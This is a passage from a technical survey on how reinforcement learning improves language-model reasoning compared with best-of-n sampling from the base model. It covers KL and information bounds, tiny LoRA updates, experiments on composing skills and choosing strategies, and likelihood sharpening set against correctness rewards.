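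If training on the two-step problems raises the success rate of each step to 0.95, the model also solves longer problems much more often. The last column shows how many base-model draws it takes to match one answer from the trained policy.

| Steps | Base success rate | Trained success rate | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 90% | 8 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 77% | 47 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 60% | 935 |
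| 20 | 0.000095% | 36% | 465,000 |
| 40 | 9 × 10^(−11)% | 13% | 150 billion |

The selection on two-step problems is equivalent to only about 8 draws. On 20-step problems, the same improvement is equivalent to 465,000 draws, even if the run never solved, or never attempted, a problem of that length. A trained policy's equivalent n on a hard problem can therefore be far larger than the total number of attempts in the run.

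This is consistent with the result that no policy beats best-of-n at the same KL on a single pass/fail prompt. Raising each step's success rate from 0.5 to 0.95 adds at least 0.49 nats of KL per step, or 9.9 nats over 20 steps. Best-of-465,000 reaches the same 36% overall success rate at a KL of 4.3 nats. The trained policy needs far fewer draws, but its KL is higher because it improves the steps in all of its answers, including those that still fail from one mistake.

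The example depends on the long problem using the same steps as the short ones. If 5 of the 20 steps require something that never comes up in the short problems, and the success rate on each of those steps stays at 0.5, the success rate on the whole problem falls from 36% to 1.4%. Matching that rate would still take about 15,000 draws from the base model. But if just one step requires an idea that the base model produces one time in a million, and training doesn't make that idea more likely, the trained policy will solve the problem less than one time in a million.

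Multiplying the success rates of separate steps also assumes that errors are independent. If they aren't, it can make a problem look much further out of the base model's reach than it is. For example, if the base model chooses a good approach half of the time and then gets 90% of steps right, and otherwise gets only 10% right, each step is still right half of the time overall, but the model solves the 20-step problem in 6% of attempts. A policy that solves it 36% of the time would then be equivalent to only 7 draws from the base model. Errors may also become more common as an answer gets longer, which would lower the trained policy's success rate. If its success rate per step fell to 0.90, it would solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time.

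Finally, the training set must contain short problems, or something else that rewards partial success. A reward that counted correct steps would work even on a single 20-step problem. The best of 4 base-model answers has about 12.3 correct steps on average. If the policy learns how often each step is right in these best answers, and then samples the steps independently, it gets each step right 61% of the time, and the best of 4 of its new answers averages about 14.5 correct steps. After six rounds, over 90% of its answers are entirely correct. Two hundred groups of 4 per round, or 4,800 draws in total, would be enough to estimate these frequencies to within a few percentage points.

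Six exact rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-4,096, which would return a fully correct answer only 0.4% of the time. The policy that learns steps separately does much better because it can combine correct steps from different answers, while best-of-n must return one of its sampled answers unchanged.

Foster and colleagues prove a related result for exploration one or a few tokens at a time. If a model that writes one token at a time can represent the tilted distribution, their step-by-step algorithm depends on a token-level coverage coefficient instead of the one for whole answers. In the 20-step example, with one token per step, always taking the correct step doubles the probability of each correct step and makes the complete correct answer about a million times as likely. The proof makes strong assumptions about the form of the value function, which predicts the eventual reward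 from a partial answer, so it shows what is possible in principle rather than what GRPO achieves.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that learning carried over between problems in their puzzle experiment. A model learned to switch tools on one rule even though it had never tried the alternative for that rule during training. Experiments are needed to determine whether this also happens with long chains of reasoning in large models.

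### Bits learned and bits of selection

A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, so reinforcement learning may receive only one bit for an answer of hundreds of thousands of tokens, while pretraining receives a signal at every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses why it can seem surprising that such a sparse signal improves models as much as it does.

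*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the one-bit limit more precise. A policy-gradient update is the product of an advantage and a direction, which is the change in the weights that would make the sampled answer more likely. Given the current policy, the direction doesn't depend on the reward function, so any new information about the reward must come through the advantage. If the advantage can take only B values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. Thinking Machines also points out that a starting policy that never earns any reward learns nothing, because its advantage never varies.

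Most pass/fail results carry less than one bit. A result carries one bit at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits on average at 1%, because failure is expected. At one in a million, it carries 0.00002 bits. When the success rate p is small, finding a success takes 1/p draws on average, and together those draws carry about log₂(1/p) + 1.44 bits, which is 21.4 bits for p at one in a million. The filtered model is log₂(1/p) bits away from the base model, or 19.9 bits for the same p. On an isolated prompt, the information received is therefore only slightly more than the selection it makes possible.

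When prompts have something in common, the model can reuse the same information across them. Suppose each step of the 20-step problem is a choice between two equally likely methods, and the same method is always right. The model has only one bit to learn, but once it has learned that bit, each answer to a 20-step problem contains 20 bits of selection, and each answer to a 40-step problem contains 40. KL measures the selection in each answer, so it can exceed the number of bits that training supplied.

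Counting bits helps predict how large a change to the weights training needs. Thinking Machines compared training all of a model's weights with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They used about 10,000 problems from MATH with 32 answers each, so at one bit per answer, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trainable parameters, almost ten times the number of bits, and it performed as well as full training in their mathematics experiments.

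At one bit per answer, the 5.3 million answers used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning supply at most about 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predict that a small LoRA could reproduce the model's results. They also caution that this limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end. An algorithm that also learned to predict what it observes along the way could extract more information from each answer.

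In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the trainable part much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the model's weight matrices along a few of their main directions. Fixed random matrices determine how these directions combine, and a short list of trainable numbers sets how much of each random matrix to use. All layers can share the same list. Morris and colleagues used GRPO with an exact-match reward to train 13 such numbers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. The numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

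In the main comparison by Morris and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. They attribute the gap to what the model has to store under each method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of an example answer, including irrelevant details. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples new answers, so the effects of features that influence the reward accumulate, while those of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

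How impressive the result is depends on the starting accuracy. A separate table in the same paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model on GSM8K, which would leave a gain of only 3.6 percentage points for the 13-parameter version in that table. The gains on harder problems are more convincing:

| Trained parameters | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6% | 30.0% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
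| 13 | 74.6% | 54.5% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 57.5% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 62.5% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters gave about two-thirds of the average improvement from training all the model's parameters. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so the 208 bits in those thirteen parameters come to less than 0.03 bits per problem. The update could have stored the answers to at most a handful of problems, so its effect must come from a change that applies to many problems at once. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and learned mainly a different style, such as writing longer answers.

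This fits the selection view, since a short instruction can bring out abilities that a model already has but can't contain much new mathematics. But the results cover only mathematics, and the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five parameters.

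Training can select among a model's answers without any outside information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied training in which the reward is the log-probability the model gives to its own complete answer. This training, which they call sharpening, aims for a model that usually gives the base model's most likely answer. The base model's weights already determine that answer, but finding it can be very hard, because choosing the most likely token at each position doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer. In their experiments, choosing the highest-scoring of 50 sampled answers often gave higher accuracy than choosing the most likely token at each position.

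Sampling still takes many draws even though the model has nothing to learn from outside. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the base model's probability of its most likely answer. They prove that, for some families of models, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of draws roughly proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers comes close to this minimum. Because the coefficient averages 1/p, the prompts with the lowest p dominate it. If p is 50% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, the coefficient is 501.

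Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid this dependence. The number of samples it needs then depends on how much the outcome for one answer reveals about other answers in the given family of models. In favourable cases it needs far fewer samples than sampling from the base model alone, but in the worst case it has no advantage.

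## Have trained models solved what the base model practically never samples?

Experiments on artificial tasks show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways its base model seldom manages, but that this often fails when training starts with problems that are too hard. It is harder to show that one answer from a trained policy is worth more than hundreds from its base. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, training three small models on correctness improved them more than training them on their own confidence, but using a perfect checker to choose among 16 base-model answers would have done better still.

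### What a convincing result would look like

A demanding test compares the trained policy's pass@1 with the base model's pass@k, at the largest k measured. The problems must be new to the policy, and their answers must be hard to guess. If the trained policy's pass@1 is higher, then on at least some problems a single one of its answers is more likely to be correct than the best of k base-model answers, as chosen by a perfect checker.

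A trained policy can beat the base model much more easily when both get k attempts, because training only has to make rare successes somewhat more common.

The base model fails all k attempts with probability (1−p)^k, which is about 5% when p is 3/k. So k failures show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/k, but they don't show that it is zero. The last column below gives the corresponding minimum for log(1/p), the KL of the filtered model.

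| Failures without a success | Upper limit on p | Minimum for log(1/p) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| 128 | 2.3% | 3.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 5.8 |
| 262,144 | 0.0011% | 11.4 |

These limits hold for a problem chosen in advance. If researchers sample from the base model on a large benchmark and then select the problems it never solved, it will have failed some of them by chance. Among 1,000 problems with a success rate of 0.5% each, about six would have no correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Drawing fresh answers for the selected problems removes this bias.

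Pooling attempts over many problems gives a much tighter limit on the base model's average success rate. The last row of the table corresponds to 1,024 failures on each of 256 problems. If a trained policy solved 30% of such problems in one attempt, the base model would need at least 31,000 attempts per problem to match it.

### Learning to combine known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled what the base model knew by teaching it invented skills. The skills were 25 short functions that change a string, for example by removing vowels or doubling every letter, and they had meaningless names like func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved problems with one function while it could see the code. They then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the code removed from the prompts, so that it had to remember what each name meant. This fine-tuned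 model is the base model in their comparison.

The reinforcement learning stage then used a pass/fail reward, 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. One run trained only on single functions, another only on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a third on both. The training problems used one group of functions, and the test problems combined functions from another group.

Training on single functions raised accuracy on single-function problems to about 90%, but accuracy on three-function problems stayed near zero. Training that included pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model had never trained on problems that long. Using the average accuracies before training as p, log(1/p) is 3.0 nats for three functions and 4.6 for four.

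These gains could represent a modest amount of selection. If all problems with the same number of functions were equally hard, one trained answer would succeed as often as the best of 7 base-model answers on problems with three functions, and the best of 16 on problems with four. Both figures are minimums, because the base model's average pass@k grows more slowly with k when difficulty varies.

With five functions, the trained policy's lead grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Training must therefore have raised the success rate on at least a quarter of these problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on standard benchmarks, where the base model caught up as k grew. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because base models already do well on those benchmarks with many attempts, so there is little incentive to develop a new skill during training.

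But these results don't show whether the trained policy passes the more demanding test. It solved only a few per cent of the five-function problems in one attempt, so it would pass only if the base model solved even fewer in 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues plot the base model's curve but don't make this comparison.

The base model is unlikely to guess a whole string, but it can sometimes pass while overlooking a function, because some functions don't change their input. For example, removing everything that isn't a letter has no effect on a string of letters. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. More than half of the base model's answers ignored the composition, for instance by applying only one function. After training on pairs of functions, this mistake disappeared, and the main remaining error was applying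 an individual function wrongly. If the base model's few successes came mostly from overlooking functions that had no effect, the averages understate how much training improved performance on the other problems.

The base model could already solve some problems with two functions, so a pass/fail reward was enough to teach it to work through functions in order. Longer problems need the same skill, so learning it on the easier problems helped the model solve the harder ones. The relative gain grew from a factor of 6 with three functions to 15 with four, which is the kind of growth we would expect from the 20-step example if training improves a step that all the problems share.

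The skill also carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs, and none on Countdown, it solved 35%. Matching that by best-of-n sampling from the earlier model would take at least 2.3 draws per problem. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely, so the training didn't replace missing knowledge.

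*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* makes this argument more generally. It describes a solution as a series of hidden choices among reusable steps, and attributes reinforcement learning's gains on unfamiliar problems to new combinations of familiar steps.

### Why imitation did worse

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own passing answers to the same pairs, sampling new answers in each round. The fine-tuned model reached 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems, while reinforcement learning on pairs reached 64% and 27% respectively. The gap is much larger than in the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, where training on correct answers alone came within a percentage point of GRPO.

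Shortcuts may explain part of the difference. If an answer skips a function and still passes because that function didn't affect the result, imitation teaches the model to skip functions. Reinforcement learning rewards the same shortcut, but also makes it less likely whenever it leads to a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand had models write programs from a set of 119 operations on grids of integers, and running a program showed whether it was correct. In supervised fine-tuning, a handful of examples that allowed no shortcut taught the models to combine operations, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not.

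Reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. Ma and Anand measured this with pass@64, which can miss large relative gains on very hard problems. If training raised a success rate from 0.001% to 0.1%, pass@64 would still be only about 6%.

### When the training problems don't provide a route

Training a model on skills separately usually isn't enough for it to solve problems that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on each of two skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on both, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required the two together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on individual skills may not be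 enough for combined tasks, and that training on combined tasks helps with the individual skills.

Training on combined problems can also fail if the problems are too hard at the start. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this with chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on 512 new problems after 80 million tokens of training. A supervised warm-up on compositions brought accuracy to about 40% when the chains drew on all 21 functions, and to 48% when they used only the 11 that leave a string's length unchanged. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%, with half the total token budget of the direct run.

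The warm-up therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Compared with the warmed-up model, the reinforcement learning that followed could be equivalent to as few as 1.4 draws per answer. Researchers who compared only the final policy with the original model might attribute the whole gain to reinforcement learning, even though supervised examples had shown the model how to reach the answers.

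### Choosing a strategy or improving it

Training can raise a model's accuracy by making it choose better among the strategies it already has, or by making it carry out one of them more reliably. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses a task designed to separate these effects. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In some problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In others, it gets the result and must find the starting number.

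A model can reason forwards by applying the operations in order, or backwards by undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning suits problems that ask for the result, and backward reasoning those that ask for the start. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five steps. One version learned only forward reasoning, one only backward, and one a random mixture. They then applied GRPO with a pass/fail reward. The table shows pass@1 on problems with six to nine steps.

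| Strategies taught | Problem asks for | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Result | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Start | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Result | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Start | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Result | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Start | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

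With only 11 possible answers, uniform guessing succeeds 9.1% of the time. The single-strategy models were barely above this level on the type of problem that didn't suit them, and reinforcement learning didn't help. A lack of rewards can't be the reason, since even a model that only guessed would get at least one answer right in 53% of groups of 8, though a lucky guess doesn't show how to solve the problem. Guessing also makes pass@k useless here, because 32 guesses include the right answer 95% of the time.

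The model that could use both strategies learned to match them to the problems within about 40 training steps, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute most of this gain to choosing the right strategy. Judging by the table, the two effects don't seem to have fixed shares of the gain, because each makes the other more valuable.

Suppose the model had the same skill at each strategy as the models that learned only one. If it chose perfectly between strategies but its skill did not improve, accuracy would rise 21 points to about 68%, and improved skill would then add the other 28. If skill improved first while the model still chose at random, accuracy would reach only about 54%, and choosing better would add the remaining 41 points.

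Neither effect required much selection. Choosing between two equally likely strategies takes at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Improving backward reasoning from 38.9% to 96.0% requires at least 0.76 nats, and best-of-n sampling could match that improvement with as few as 6.5 draws. The base model already solved these problems fairly often, so the experiment shows how training uses existing strategies but doesn't test problems the base model practically never solves.

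A reasoning pattern that becomes common during training need not be a new ability. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the share of training problems that asked for the result from 50% to 75% and 90%, the share of answers that used forward reasoning closely tracked it. The model had learned when to use forward reasoning, though researchers who looked only at the answers might have concluded that training favoured it in general.

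Krishnamurthy and colleagues also chained several problems, so that the answer to one part became an input to the next. Reinforcement learning improved performance on chains with three to five parts if fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. They note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

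The training problems may account for the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their base model sometimes solved and could rarely have solved by guessing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on longer chains with only 11 possible answers, so a model that had never seen a chain might have passed mostly by luck. The experiments also differ in task and model size, so this is only a possible explanation.

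### Longer training

Most of these runs were short, and longer training might produce solutions that they missed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that new capabilities appear to emerge in *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues' study of prolonged training on challenging problems. They also cite the sustained gains in *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues' study of how reinforcement learning unlocks new algorithms. But they cite *The Invisible Leash*, by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that training concentrates probability on successful answers already within the base model's reach.

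One way to compare such claims is to count the problems that only the trained policy solves and those that only the base model solves. Both counts depend heavily on k, the number of attempts per problem. Suppose training raises the success rate from 0.05% to 5% on ten problems and lowers it from 0.5% to 0.05% on ten others. With 128 attempts per problem, the expected counts are about ten gains and four losses. With 8,192 attempts, both are below one, because both models would solve nearly everything. The base model may therefore solve a problem counted as a gain at k = 128 if it is given a few thousand attempts.

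Longer training can also remove steps that rare solutions depend on. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO suppresses low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When an answer fails, the update makes all its tokens less likely, including any useful expressions of doubt. If a solution depends on a token whose probability falls from 2% to 0.02%, that solution becomes a hundred times rarer.

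A general bonus for randomness didn't solve this, because it also made irrelevant words more common, and training collapsed sooner. The researchers instead added a penalty that protects a token in a failed answer if it is among the least likely in the batch but still has more than 2% of the probability of the most likely alternative. With this penalty, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model for about 3,000 steps without a collapse. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods. More stable training gives a model more time to find rare solutions, but higher average accuracy doesn't show that it found any.

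### Confidence is not the same as correctness

Sharpening by a model's own likelihood, which Huang, Block and colleagues studied, favours answers to which the model already gives high probability, whereas an external check favours correct answers, however unlikely they are. Suppose a base model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 1% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over many others. Squaring every probability and rescaling lowers the correct answer's share to about 0.03%, while filtering with a perfect check raises it to 100%.

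Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two kinds of reward in the same training framework. One reward was correctness, and the other was the log-probability that the base model gives to the whole answer, which they call distribution sharpening. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the MATH dataset and a newer 4-billion-parameter model on harder problems. The table shows the score of each run's best checkpoint, in per cent.

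| Starting model and benchmark | Base pass@1 | Trained on likelihood, pass@1 | Trained on correctness, pass@1 | Base pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 25.2 | 26.6 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 51.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | 10.8 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
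| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 16.6 | 21.1 |

Training on correctness gave the higher pass@1 in every row, though only by half a point on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, training on likelihood produced a fifth of the gain that correctness did for the Llama model and three-fifths for the Qwen2.5 model. So the model's own confidence explains some of the improvement, but how much depends on the model and the benchmark.

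Training on likelihood was also unstable. When run to the end, it reduced MATH-500 accuracy to 19.6% for the Qwen2.5 model and 1.9% for the Llama model. Mittal and colleagues blame the objective rather than the optimisation, because the measured reward kept rising in the run they examined in detail. Every additional token lowers an answer's total probability, so the most likely answer may be a very short one. A 10-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about one in a thousand, compared with about 7 in a trillion for a 500-token solution at 0.95 per token. Likelihood training no longer collapsed in this way when they fixed the answer length.

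Some methods search for likely answers without changing the model. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step, scored 69.2% on MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5 model, better than training on correctness. Power sampling draws whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability under the base model. With a power of 4, it scored 30.7% on Minerva, also better than training. On easier benchmarks, a good search for probable answers can match the gains from training on correctness.

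On AIME and HMMT, neither method was much better than ordinary sampling, and both were often worse. But these tests may understate what sharpening can do. With a power of 1, the power sampler should reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, yet it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.5% for ordinary sampling. Unless chance explains this gap, the sampling procedure itself lowered accuracy.

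The last column of the table is the relevant one for this section's test. In all seven rows, the base model's pass@16 is higher than the pass@1 of the policy trained on correctness. Training on correctness beat training on likelihood, but the resulting accuracy was still below what a perfect checker could achieve by selecting from 16 base-model answers.

Training on correctness raised the Qwen3 model's pass@16 from 45.6% to 64.4% on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 48.9% on AIME 2025 and from 21.1% to 26.7% on HMMT. But training on likelihood, without any information about which answers were correct, raised it to 60.0%, 53.3% and 30.0% on the same tests. One possible reason is that likelihood training steadily shortened the model's answers, which were limited to 4,096 tokens during training. If the tests used a similar limit, shorter answers would have been more likely to finish, which could have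 raised both pass@1 and pass@16 without the model learning to solve anything new.
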